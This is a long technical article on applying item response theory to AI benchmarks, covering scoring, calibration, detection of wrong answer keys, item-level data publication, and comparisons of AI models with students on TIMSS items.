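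Model A's weighted score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. To find the θ at which the expected score is also 2, a computer can start at θ = 0, where the expected score is 1.81, or 0.19 too low. The expected score rises there at a rate of 1.28 per unit of θ, so the next guess is 0.19/1.28, or about 0.15. One more step gives 0.14, where the expected contributions of the five items are 0.319 + 0.290 + 0.535 + 0.552 + 0.304 = 2.000. Model B's weighted score is 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5, and the same procedure gives θ = 1.69.

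Under the one-parameter model, where every a is 1, both weighted scores are 3 and both models get a θ of about 0.45.

### Why harder items do not automatically earn more credit

Model B solved the harder items and got the higher score, but those items also have the higher discriminations, so the example doesn't establish that IRT gives more credit for harder items. IRT is commonly described that way. Fang and colleagues, for instance, write in their introduction that getting two hard items right implies higher proficiency than getting one easy item and one hard item right. The table below shows the scores for the same two sets of answers when the difficulties stay the same and the other parameters change.

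| Item parameters | θ for A (easy items right) | θ for B (hard items right) |
|---|---|---|
| a rises from 0.5 to 2, as above | 0.14 | 1.69 |
| a = 1 for every item | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| a falls from 2 to 0.5 (the same values in reverse order) | 0.87 | −1.03 |
| a = 1 and c = 0.25 for every item | 0.11 | −1.15 |

Reversing the discriminations puts Model A almost two units ahead. Real tests can also have easy items that discriminate more than hard ones. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, fitted the two-parameter model to 1,500 students' answers to 31 multiple-choice mathematics items from a Colorado state test. The second-easiest item had the highest discrimination, 2.09, while the hardest had a discrimination of only 0.51. A right answer to the easy item therefore counted about four times as much as a right answer to the hard one. Guessing may partly explain the hard item's low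 discrimination, because weak students who guess correctly flatten its curve.

The one-parameter model ignores which items a test taker got right. Model B succeeded on hard items but failed two easy ones, and those failures count against it exactly as much as the successes count for it. With every a equal to 1, A's answers are about 20 times as likely as B's at every value of θ. B's answers are therefore surprising, but because the ratio does not change with θ, they do not indicate a higher or lower proficiency than A's.

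Difficulty does affect scores when test takers get different items. If Model B had taken a test on which every item was one unit harder, with every a still equal to 1, three right answers would have given it a θ of 1.45 instead of 0.45. When everyone takes the same items, the one-parameter model ranks test takers exactly as percentage correct does.

In the two-parameter model, one heavily weighted item can count as much as several others combined. A third model that solved only Item 5 would have a weighted score of 2, the same as Model A, which solved three items, and so the same θ of 0.14. If that one answer was a lucky guess or came from the training data, the score would be far too high.

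The three-parameter model deals with the lucky guess. It replaces the fixed weight a with one that depends on θ:

weight = a × (P − c) / (P(1 − c))

We can read the fraction as the share of right answers at that proficiency that come from knowing the answer rather than guessing. For Item 5 with c = 0.25, the fraction is 97% at θ = 2 but only 7% at θ = −1. A weak test taker's right answer to this item counts for little because it was probably a guess. Model B falls to −1.15 in the last row of the table because it missed the easy items, which makes it look like a weak test taker who guessed correctly on the hard ones. If all five items in the original example have c = 0.25, the model that solved only Item 5 has no finite maximum-likelihood score. It did worse than blind guessing would on average, and the likelihood keeps rising as θ falls.

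Psychometricians disagree about whether a test should have items with different discriminations. As Truong and Koyejo describe the dispute, followers of Rasch see unequal discriminations as a sign that the items do not all measure the same thing, and would remove the items that do not fit. Others would keep them and use a model that describes them better. The first approach is practical because the number of correct answers then contains all the information the answers provide about θ, and anyone can check it. But removing items also changes what the test covers. If a benchmark author dropped every geometry item for having an unusual discrimination, the scale would be neater, but the benchmark would no longer cover geometry.

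### Test information and the standard error

The same formulas show how precise a score is. An item tells us most about test takers for whom the result is uncertain, and an item with high discrimination tells us more than one with low discrimination. Under the two-parameter model, the information from one item is:

Iᵢ(θ) = aᵢ² Pᵢ(θ)(1 − Pᵢ(θ))

With guessing, the formula becomes a² × ((P − c)/(1 − c))² × (1 − P)/P, which is always smaller for the same a, b and θ. Test information is the sum over the items, and the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is:

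SE(θ) = 1 / √I(θ)

Here are the values for the five-item test:

| θ | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.28 | 1.89 |
| 0 | 1.28 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 3.57 |

The test measures proficiency most precisely near 0.9, because its two most discriminating items have difficulties of 0.5 and 1. It gives almost no information about a model with a proficiency of 4, which would get nearly every item right. Unlike in classical test theory, the measurement error depends on the test taker's proficiency.

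Model A's standard error is 0.84 and Model B's is 0.94. The difference between their scores is 1.55, with a standard error of √(0.84² + 0.94²), or about 1.26. This is weak evidence that B is better, even though the two-parameter scores look far apart. The formula is also an approximation, and a rough one for so few items. Reducing A's standard error to 0.3 would take about eight times as many items of the same kind, or 40 in all.

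According to Livingston, test developers choose items with high information near the pass mark if the test has one, and items whose information peaks at many different levels if the test has to cover a wide range of proficiency. But two items on quite different topics can have nearly identical information curves, so developers still need the blueprint to decide what the items should be about.

### Perfect papers and the posterior mean

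A model that answers all five items correctly has a weighted score of 5.5, the highest possible. No finite θ gives an expected score of 5.5, because every P stays below 1. The likelihood is 0.12 at θ = 1, 0.69 at θ = 3 and 0.81 at θ = 4, and it keeps rising towards 1 without reaching a peak, so the maximum-likelihood score is infinite. When every answer is wrong, the score is minus infinity. In Briggs's Colorado data, the software reported plus infinity for the two students who got every item right and minus infinity for the one who got none right.

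The usual remedy is to add an assumption about the group that the test taker comes from. This assumption is called the prior. It is often a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which treats extreme proficiencies as unlikely before anyone sees the answers. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, and its mean can serve as the score. Software works it out on a grid of values θ₁, θ₂ and so on:

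posterior mean = Σ θₖL(θₖ)wₖ / Σ L(θₖ)wₖ

The weight wₖ is the prior probability of the grid point θₖ. The result is an average of all the grid points, in which a point counts more if it has a high prior probability and makes the observed answers likely. According to Taschetto and Fileto, Brazil's education authority scores the national university entrance exam this way, with 40 grid points and a standard normal prior.

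| Answers | Maximum likelihood (standard error) | Posterior mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.14 (0.84) | 0.01 (0.67) |
| Model B | 1.69 (0.94) | 1.04 (0.64) |
| All five right | infinite | 1.47 (0.67) |

The prior pulls every score here strongly towards 0 because five answers are little evidence. The perfect paper's posterior mean is even lower than Model B's maximum-likelihood score, so a ranking that mixed the two methods could put the perfect paper below Model B. For high scores, the choice of prior can matter as much as the answers. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the perfect paper's score from 1.47 to 2.64.

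Bock and Mislevy point out in *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment* that no estimate has a smaller average squared error than the posterior mean over the population that the prior describes. But the posterior mean is biased towards the population mean for individuals far from it. They consider comparisons between people fair if everyone has the same prior and scores of the same precision. Comparisons between AI models can easily break the second condition. If one model had answered 500 items and another only 50, the second model's score would shrink further towards the mean.

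The prior is also harder to justify for AI models than for students, because researchers choose which models to test, whereas a national exam has a real population of candidates. Maximum likelihood, which Fang and colleagues used on the grounds that it is unbiased, is only approximately unbiased, and only on tests with many items. On a short test, it tends to exaggerate high and low scores, and it gives no usable score to a model that answers every item correctly.

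With either method, answering every question correctly shows that the model is strong, but not how strong it is. As Livingston says, finding that out would take a harder test.

### The zero and the unit of the scale

The answers do not determine where zero falls on the proficiency scale, so a θ of 0 does not mean that the test taker knows nothing. In the one-parameter model, we could add 10 to every proficiency and every difficulty without changing the gaps between them or any of the probabilities. In the two-parameter model, the answers do not determine the size of the unit either. We could multiply every θ and every b by 100, add 500 to each, and divide every a by 100, and the curves would give the same probabilities.

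Analysts fix the scale by convention. They might set the average proficiency of a reference group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, or set the average difficulty to 0. They also need a convention for direction, because reversing the sign of every θ, a and b leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) requires every discrimination to be zero or positive, so that a higher θ always means a better model.

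Many testing programmes then rescale the results to avoid negative numbers and decimals. TIMSS (2024) set the mean of the national averages in its 1995 survey to 500 and the standard deviation to 100, separately for each grade and subject, and has kept those scales ever since. If the reference group in the five-item example had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula would be:

scaled score = 500 + 100θ

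Model A would score 514 and Model B 669, with standard errors of 84 and 94. Item 5 would have a difficulty of 600 and a discrimination of 0.02, and Model B's chance of answering it correctly would still be 80%.

A model that scores 600 is one standard deviation above a model that scores 500, but it is not 20% better, because ratios of these scores have no meaning. Differences are easier to interpret, at least in the one-parameter model, where adding one unit to θ multiplies the odds of a right answer by e on every item. But this interpretation depends on the logistic curve, and if we stretched the upper part of the scale and adjusted the curves to match, they would fit the same answers equally well. We therefore have to accept the logistic curve as the natural one before we can use the data to claim that Model B is further above Model A than Model A is above Model C.

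### Calibrating the items

So far we have taken the item parameters as known. In practice, analysts have to estimate them from a response matrix, a step called calibration. This is difficult because the test takers' proficiencies are also unknown, so item 5 may look hard only because the group was weak.

One method, joint maximum likelihood, estimates all the parameters at once by choosing the values of θ, a and b that make the whole response matrix most likely. But each new test taker adds another θ to estimate, and on a short test the errors in these estimates bias the item parameters, however many people take it. Truong and Koyejo expect the bias to be small on benchmarks with more than about 100 items. For the one-parameter model, conditional maximum likelihood avoids this problem by comparing only test takers with the same number of correct answers. Their proficiencies then drop out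 of the formula, leaving only the difficulties to estimate.

The more general method is marginal maximum likelihood. It assumes that the proficiencies follow a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates the item parameters without settling on a single θ for each test taker. A common way to do this, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current item parameters, work out how probable each point on a grid of proficiencies is for each test taker, given that person's answers.
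2. Add these probabilities up to get the expected number of test takers at each point and the expected number who got each item right, then refit each item's curve to those numbers.

The algorithm starts with rough guesses and repeats the steps until the parameters barely change. The analyst can then hold the item parameters fixed and score the original test takers or new ones.

Fitting more complex curves requires more answers. Livingston thinks most experts would accept at least 150 responses per item for the one-parameter model and 250 for the two-parameter model, though many would want more. The three-parameter model requires still larger samples, and its results tend to be very similar. The MMLU-Pro matrix has responses from only 48 AI models, well below these figures. The standard error formula treats the item parameters as exact, so it understates a score's uncertainty when those parameters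 were estimated from a small group.

### What the models assume

All of these calculations depend on three assumptions. The first is that the items measure a single dimension, so that one number contains everything about a test taker that affects the chance of a right answer. Real tests rarely satisfy this exactly. Livingston gives the example of a history test with items on government, technology and culture, which could still be close enough to one dimension for IRT to work well. If the skills are more separate, θ becomes a blend of them, and the discriminations help determine the mix. An analyst can instead estimate several proficiencies with a multidimensional model:

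P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + z)))

Each θ is a separate proficiency, each *a* measures how strongly the item depends on that proficiency, and *z* sets how easy the item is overall. Even when a model with one dimension fits well, the fit does not show what that dimension is.

The second assumption, local independence, is that among test takers of equal proficiency, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. We relied on it when we multiplied the five probabilities together. Several questions about one passage can violate it, because a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Near-copies of the same problem can also violate it. If Item 5 appeared twice with different names in the story, the formulas would count it as two pieces of evidence, and the standard error would shrink even though the second copy added almost no information.

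The third is monotonicity, which means that a higher proficiency never lowers the chance of a right answer. Every curve above rises from left to right as long as a is positive. An item with a wrong answer key can break this rule, since the strongest models may be the most likely to give the correct answer, which the key marks as wrong.

A student might answer the same item differently on another day, but an AI model that always picks its most likely next word will often give the same answer every time, so its chance of getting a particular item right is close to either 0 or 1. Truong and Koyejo note that this changes how we should interpret the curves. Livingston's interpretation still works, because a probability of 0.70 can mean that 70% of models with the same proficiency would get the item right.

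## Finding wrong and uninformative test items

Calibration produces a curve for any item, even one whose answer key is wrong. Test makers therefore check each item before they use it to score anyone, a step they call item analysis. They look at the share of test takers who got the item right and at the item's discrimination. They can measure discrimination with the IRT parameter a, or with an older measure that needs no curve, the correlation between test takers' results on the item and their scores on the rest of the test. In this invented example, six models answer three items.

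| Score on the other items | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Item Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Item R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.88 |

Item P separates the strong models from the weak ones. Item Q barely separates them. It may be so hard that all the models guess, its wording may be unclear, or it may test a skill that the other items don't. On Item R, the weak models succeed and the strong ones fail. The answer key may be wrong, or the grading software may reject correct answers in the format that strong models use. If R stays in the test, the strong models lose points they deserve. Under the two-parameter model, R's discrimination parameter, a, would be negative, so an answer marked correct would lower a model's proficiency score.

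TIMSS (2025) tries out its items in a field test. It also computes each item's percentage correct and its correlation with the total score in every country, and the participating countries review the results. It is best to drop bad items before scoring, because a developer who already knows the scores could favour one test taker, even unintentionally, when choosing which items to drop.

AI researchers can run the same checks on existing benchmarks. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 66 models to 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. Three of the items had discriminations of 0.84, −0.07 and −0.45. With 66 models, the standard error for an item whose true discrimination is zero is about 0.12. The item at −0.07 could therefore be merely uninformative, but the item at −0.45 almost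 certainly has a negative true discrimination.

A negative discrimination doesn't prove that an item is faulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show that every item should correlate positively with the total score if that score captures all the information the test provides about proficiency. But a sound item can break this rule if it depends on a second skill that high scorers tend to lack. They therefore used the statistics only to choose items for experts to read. In each of nine benchmarks, experts read the 50 most suspicious items and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. In one GSM8K item, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". An item from a Thai exam lost its correct option when scanning software misread the numeral seven as a three. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations,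 since similar models add little information.

### A curve with a ceiling

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, designed a more specific test for wrong keys. They gave 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models from 2023 to 2026, leaving out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers closely matched another's. Three of the benchmarks have factual multiple-choice items: GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K. In the other four, RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, each item has a prompt and two or more responses, and the key marks the best response. Developers use these four benchmarks to test reward models, which score other models' responses during training. Six of the 114 models were reward models.

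The method uses the four-parameter model:

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new parameter d is the probability that an extremely strong model matches the key, called the ceiling or upper asymptote. The three-parameter model fixes d at 1. For an item with two options, a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the chance of matching the key rises from 51% at θ = −2 to 99% at θ = 2 if d is 1, but falls from 49% to 1% if d is 0.

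Fitting this model to everything at once would mean estimating about 80,000 parameters, and the software can get stuck on a poor solution. Land and Bikel worked in two stages:

1. They estimated the models' proficiencies from 16,300 items whose discrimination, measured against the other items in the same part of the benchmark, was above 0.2. They fixed c at the chance level and d at 1, and used one value of a for each of the 32 parts. This kept most of the suspicious items from influencing the proficiency scale.
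2. They held the proficiencies fixed and fitted all four parameters to each item separately, including items they had left out of the first stage.

The second stage covered 19,164 items. Land and Bikel had already removed 137 on which the most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer.

They could have ranked the items by d, but most of the estimates were practically 1, and one item with a wrong key got a d of 0.73 because the software had settled on a poor solution. Instead, they fitted each item twice more, once with d fixed at 0 and once with d fixed at 1, and compared the results:

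Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over the models. A positive Δℓ means the answers fit better if stronger models are less likely to match the key. One GSM8K item asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the key has 150. The item's Δℓ is 0.105, which multiplied by 114 models gives about 12. The models' answers are therefore e¹², or about 160,000, times as likely under the falling curve as under the rising one. This figure exaggerates the evidence because it assumes the models are independent, and many share training data.

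### What the method found

Δℓ was positive for 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. Land and Bikel compared their ranking with reference labels that classed each key as correct, wrong or subjective. They also tried simpler ways to rank the items. The table shows the share of top-ranked items with wrong keys, leaving out the subjective ones.

| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood comparison (Δℓ) | 98% | 95% |
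| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on the four item parameters | 93% | 90% |
| Lowest correlation with the other items | 98% | 88% |
| Lowest ceiling (d) | 95% | 87% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 73.5% |
| Lowest discrimination (a) in a two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% |

The ordinary correlation from item analysis did just as well for the first 100 items, so an author with time to review only 100 items would lose little by using it. The new method's advantage appears further down the list. If subjective items also count as faulty, 81% of all 874 flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The method also worked with fewer models, but its precision in the top 100 fell from 97% with 57 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

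The most common errors came from mechanical rules for deciding which response was better. RM-Bench, for example, pairs short responses with long ones to check whether style biases a reward model. In one item, the task is to write a program. The response marked as better only restates the request in a sentence, while the one marked as worse contains a working program. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hard chat section, but under 1% of those in the GSM8K and MATH versions.

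Other errors came from earlier benchmarks. In one calculus problem, a hawk drops its prey, which travels 209.1 metres along a curve before it lands. The answer key changed to 198.7 metres when the problem was added to MMLU-Pro, and the wrong key was then copied into JudgeBench. Both responses that models have to compare in the JudgeBench item are wrong. A third group of items had no single best answer. One says that the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and each later hour is "twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if every later hour costs $30, or $105 if the price keeps doubling.

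One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Since most of those keys are wrong, this high agreement is a bad sign. The model may have trained on these items or very similar ones, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. It may also have learned the same rules of thumb that produced the labels. Skywork has not released the training data, so Land and Bikel could not tell which explanation is right.

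### How much the 95% depends on the judge

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, produced the reference labels after reading other strong models' arguments for and against each answer key. The method also relies on strong models, since it flags items on which they reject the key. If these models and GPT-5.4 share a misconception, the method will flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 will confirm the mistake, which makes the method's precision look higher than it is.

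GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. When Land and Bikel removed it and repeated the analysis, the ranking hardly changed and the precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. The result therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's own answers, but the models could still share errors. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 of 48 runs, from 16 model configurations, gave the same wrong value for one problem, so a majority vote would have made that value the answer key. The choice of judge matters too. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), three strong models judged whether human preference labels were wrong, and all three agreed on only 48% of the pairs, mainly because some were stricter than others.

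The measured precision of 95% could be too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a key when the label "subjective" would have been better. Land and Bikel also counted every GPQA key as correct, because experts had written and checked the items, and this added one false alarm to the top 200. Land and Bikel themselves read all the most strongly flagged items outside GPQA, and many of the keys are plainly wrong. But the 95% measures agreement with GPT-5.4, and a panel of human experts might give a different figure.

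### Wrong, ambiguous or very hard

A low ceiling means that even strong models rarely match the answer key. If the key is wrong, the models may agree on the right answer. If the item is ambiguous, they may split between two readings or prefer one the author didn't intend. The item may also be sound but too hard for all the models tested, in which case the ceiling could rise once better models take the test.

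Δℓ helps with some hard items. If every model guesses, the results stay flat at the chance level, and the rising and falling curves fit about equally well. But Δℓ fails when strong models choose a wrong option more often than weak ones do. Six of the 165 GPQA items had a positive Δℓ, apparently because weak models guessed while stronger ones chose a plausible wrong answer. A wrong answer key produces the same pattern, so someone who knows the subject has to read the item.

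Items that every model fails are often faulty. Guo (2026) studied ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that people have relabelled since its release, in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. All 66 classifiers in one group missed 1,892 of its 50,000 validation images. Among the missed images for which the relabelling gave a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), 17 models all failed 188 finance questions, 75% of which lacked context needed to answer them. Making a benchmark harder by keeping whatever current models get wrong will therefore bring in many bad items.

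Correcting the keys does not always change the ranking. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a model-based audit flagged 125 medical questions. Removing them raised all twelve models' scores by two to three percentage points and barely changed their order. In *BenchMarker* (2026), badly written items moved models by up to two places. The effect can be much larger when models make few real mistakes, because faulty items then account for many of their lost points. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

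### Publishing results for each item

All these checks require a response matrix, which developers rarely publish. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database with results for 22,235 models, but contributors don't have to include item-level data. Total scores alone can be hard to interpret. For example, two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B were 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluators used different testing software.

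*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a later version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, argues for publishing item-level data by default. Evaluators already produce these data in every test run and usually discard them after computing the total. To show that sharing is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a public repository with over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. It records the item, the model's response, the score and the test conditions. Each dataset has responses from between 11 and 252 models, and the low end of that range is probably too few for reliable item analysis.

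The main drawback is that published items can end up in training data. The researchers reply that publication also makes it easier for developers to filter the items out, and lets outsiders look for signs of leakage in the responses. This helps with accidental leaks, but a developer who wants to train on the test would also find the items more easily. The researchers therefore suggest holding some items back, limiting access to registered researchers or delaying publication, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards would work.

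Another compromise would be to publish only the response matrix, with each question identified by a number. Land and Bikel's method can flag suspicious items from the matrix alone. Outsiders could then see when strong models' answers don't match an item's key, but only reviewers with access to the question could check whether the key is wrong.

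## Scoring AI models on tests built for students

Large school surveys have much of what AI benchmarks lack. Their developers work from a blueprint, try the items out on students, drop the bad ones and estimate the parameters of the rest from thousands of answers. A researcher can give the same items to an AI model and use the published parameters to convert its answers into a proficiency score on the students' scale. Researchers have tried this, or something close to it, with tests from TIMSS, Brazil, China and the United States. Most of the models they scored are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but anyone who tests a newer model this way will face the same problems these studies did.

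### Requirements for reusing a test

Fang and colleagues call their version of the method PATCH. It has five steps:

1. Define the construct, choose a model and name the human population to compare it with, such as eighth-grade students in Germany.
2. Find a test of the construct that its developers have validated on that population, or build one.
3. Turn the items into prompts and collect the model's answers.
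4. Give the same items to a representative sample of the population, and use these answers to fit and check the IRT models.
5. Use the fitted models to estimate the proficiency of the AI model and the humans, with a measure of uncertainty for each.

Building a test is slow and expensive, so most researchers will want to reuse one. Fang and colleagues require a reusable test to have a clearly defined human population, public items, and either human answers or item parameters that are available. Many well-known tests fail the second or third condition. The SAT's owner has a commercial interest in keeping items secret, and PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, reuses items to measure trends. As far as Fang and colleagues know, only certain years of TIMSS and of PIRLS, a related survey of reading at age nine or ten, meet all three conditions without a formal agreement. Their contribution includes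 machine-readable versions of 40 advanced mathematics items and 39 physics items from a 2008 survey of final-year students in ten countries.

Public TIMSS material still comes with restrictions. The IEA, which runs TIMSS, keeps the copyright, allows only non-commercial, educational and research use, and requires prior notice when its data are used in assessments or learning materials. Newer items require more negotiation. *Can Vision Language Models Be Adaptive in Mathematics Education?* (2026) used ten items from the 2019 and 2023 surveys with the IEA's official permission.

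The requirement that items be public also makes them more likely to be in a model's training data. Fang and colleagues thought this unlikely for their TIMSS items, for four reasons: the items are under copyright, they are hard to extract from the PDF, they don't appear in existing mathematics benchmarks, and the models failed to recognise the items' ID codes. None of these is strong evidence. Developers have trained models on plenty of copyrighted text, and a model could memorise a problem without memorising its ID code. A partnership with a testing institute, which Fang and colleagues also recommend, would avoid this problem because the items could stay secret.

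### The TIMSS experiment

For their demonstration, Fang and colleagues used the eighth-grade mathematics test from TIMSS 2011. The 88 released items required three different IRT models.

| Type of item | Number | IRT model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48 | Three-parameter |
| Open, right or wrong | 30 | Two-parameter |
| Open, with partial credit | 10 | Generalised partial credit |

The human comparison data came from 56 countries and regions, each typically with a random sample of about 150 schools and about 4,000 of their students. TIMSS chose these sample sizes to keep the standard error of each region's average at or below 0.035 standard deviations, or 3.5 points on its scale. Because students at the same school tend to resemble each other, a sample at the 3.5-point limit is about as precise as 800 students drawn independently.

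More than a third of the items contain a picture, so Fang and colleagues chose four models from around the end of 2023 that accept images: OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max. The researchers typed up the text with the help of character-recognition software, converted the formulas to LaTeX and attached the figures as image files. When an item required a drawing, the model had to describe the steps for completing it. The researchers then marked the answers by hand with the official TIMSS scoring guides.

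Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. To allow for this, they wrote one set of general instructions and ten variants of it, with changes as slight as a heading in capitals or a different order of bullet points. Each model therefore took the whole test eleven times and received eleven maximum-likelihood scores. They combined these by inverse variance weighting, which counts precise scores more heavily than imprecise ones. In its simplest form:

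combined θ = Σ(θₖ / SEₖ²) / Σ(1 / SEₖ²)

Here θₖ is the score from the kth set of instructions and SEₖ is its standard error.

This weighting gives a strong model's best runs the least weight, because the standard error grows with the score near the top of a test. Suppose a test has 88 equally difficult items with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, and a model gets 90% right in one run and 95% in another. Its scores are 2.20 and 2.94, with standard errors of 0.36 and 0.49. The plain average is 2.57, but the weighted one is 2.46, which would be about 11 points lower on the TIMSS scale. A run without any mistakes would have an infinite standard error and therefore a weight of zero.

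The eleven runs also use the same 88 items, so comparing them shows how much the wording of the instructions matters, but not how the model would do on other items. If the model cannot read number lines, it will probably miss the items that use them in every run, and treating the runs as independent evidence would make its score look more precise than it is.

### Did GPT-4V beat South Korea?

GPT-4V had the highest average on both scales, ahead of the other three models and every region. South Korea came second. Fang and colleagues compared the two with t-tests, in which t is the difference divided by its standard error:

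| Scale | t | Degrees of freedom | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 3.19 | 10.26 | below 0.01 |
| IRT score | 1.25 | 10.40 | 0.24 |

GPT-4V answered a significantly higher percentage of questions correctly than the average South Korean student, which Fang and colleagues took to suggest "super-human performance". On the item response theory (IRT) scale, the difference was no longer significant. They concluded that GPT-4V tied for first place with South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, and that the claim of superhuman performance was wrong.

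The second conclusion goes too far. A p-value of 0.24 means that a difference this large would not be surprising if the true averages were equal, but the same is true under many other assumptions. With t at 1.25 and about ten degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one standard error in South Korea's favour to about three and a half in GPT-4V's. The best estimate is still that GPT-4V was ahead. To show that the two were practically equal, the researchers would have had to choose a margin in advance, say 10 points, and show the whole interval fell inside it.

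Thousands of South Korean students took the test, so degrees of freedom near ten almost certainly come from the eleven prompt variants minus one. If the researchers used Welch's t-test, which produces fractional degrees of freedom like these, GPT-4V's side of the comparison accounts for about 98% of the variance on the IRT scale and 99% on percentage correct. A smaller gap relative to GPT-4V's own variation between prompts best explains the reversal, and the weighting described above may have contributed to that smaller gap. Fang and colleagues present the reversal as an example of how IRT tends to widen the confidence intervals of the human populations, but South Korea's wider interval can hardly explain the change if it contributed only 2% of the variance.

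So the test mostly measures whether the difference is large compared with the effect of rewording the instructions. That comparison is reasonable, but ten variants of one prompt are a narrow sample of the ways people might give a model a mathematics problem. Adding five more variants could make the result significant without revealing anything new about mathematical ability.

Fang and colleagues also count it as an advantage that IRT generally gave the models narrower confidence intervals than percentage correct did. This is difficult to assess, because the IRT intervals are in TIMSS points and the percentage-correct intervals are in proportions from 0 to 1. How wide they look on a chart depends on how the two axes are drawn.

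"Superhuman" is a strong word for beating a national average. Many South Korean students score above their country's average, and the whole comparison group is around fourteen years old.

### Changes in rank

The order of regions and models was otherwise similar on the two scales. Singapore and Taiwan swapped places, Gemini-Pro-Vision moved up from eighth to seventh, and Hungary dropped from 11th to 16th. These positions come from the paper's text and seem to leave out Qwen-VL-Max. In the paper's chart, which includes that model, Hungary drops from 12th to 17th.

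Fang and colleagues have a sensible explanation for the general agreement. TIMSS had already removed items that discriminated poorly and had spread the rest over a range of difficulties. On a test like that, the number of right answers contains most of the information IRT uses. They expect larger differences on benchmarks with less consistent items, but they did not test this on such a benchmark.

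Their full chart shows a much larger change that they don't discuss. Armenia falls from 13th on percentage correct to 29th on the IRT scale, while Qwen-VL-Plus rises from 31st to 22nd. Item weights alone are unlikely to explain a fall of 16 places on such a well-made test. The percentages may have left out questions that students skipped. Students who skipped hard questions would then have inflated percentages, and a region with many such students would rank higher on percentage correct. If something like this happened, part of the disagreement between the scales comes from the treatment of missing answers and has little to do with IRT.

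### Students who took only part of the test

Missing answers are normal in TIMSS because no student takes the whole test. The 2011 survey divided its eighth-grade mathematics items into 14 blocks and gave each student a booklet with two of them. Each student therefore answered about a seventh of the mathematics items, and perhaps only a few of the 88 that were later released. GPT-4V answered all 88 of the released items eleven times.

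This design lets TIMSS cover the whole curriculum without giving each student a day-long test. It works well for estimating a country's average but leaves each student's score imprecise. If a student would get 60% of all the items right, their score on a set of 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Some of the spread in students' percentage scores is therefore noise from short tests, and some may come from booklets of unequal difficulty.

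TIMSS deals with the problem by giving every student five plausible values on the IRT scale. Statisticians combine each student's answers with background information, such as questionnaire responses, to get a posterior distribution of the student's proficiency. They then draw five values from it at random. These draws are meant to describe the population, and they do that better than a best guess for each student would.

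Suppose the true proficiencies in a country are normally distributed with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and each student's posterior distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 40. The table shows how the spread changes with the scoring method.

| Score given to each student | Standard deviation | Students above 700 |
|---|---|---|
| True proficiency (unknown in practice) | 100 | 2.3% |
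| Posterior mean | 92 | 1.5% |
| Maximum likelihood | 109 | 3.3% |
| One plausible value | 100 | 2.3% |

Plausible values vary just enough to match the true distribution, whereas posterior means shrink towards the average and maximum-likelihood scores spread too far. Analysts should calculate their result once with each of the five values and then average the results. Averaging each student's five values first brings back most of the shrinkage and lowers the standard deviation in this example to about 93.

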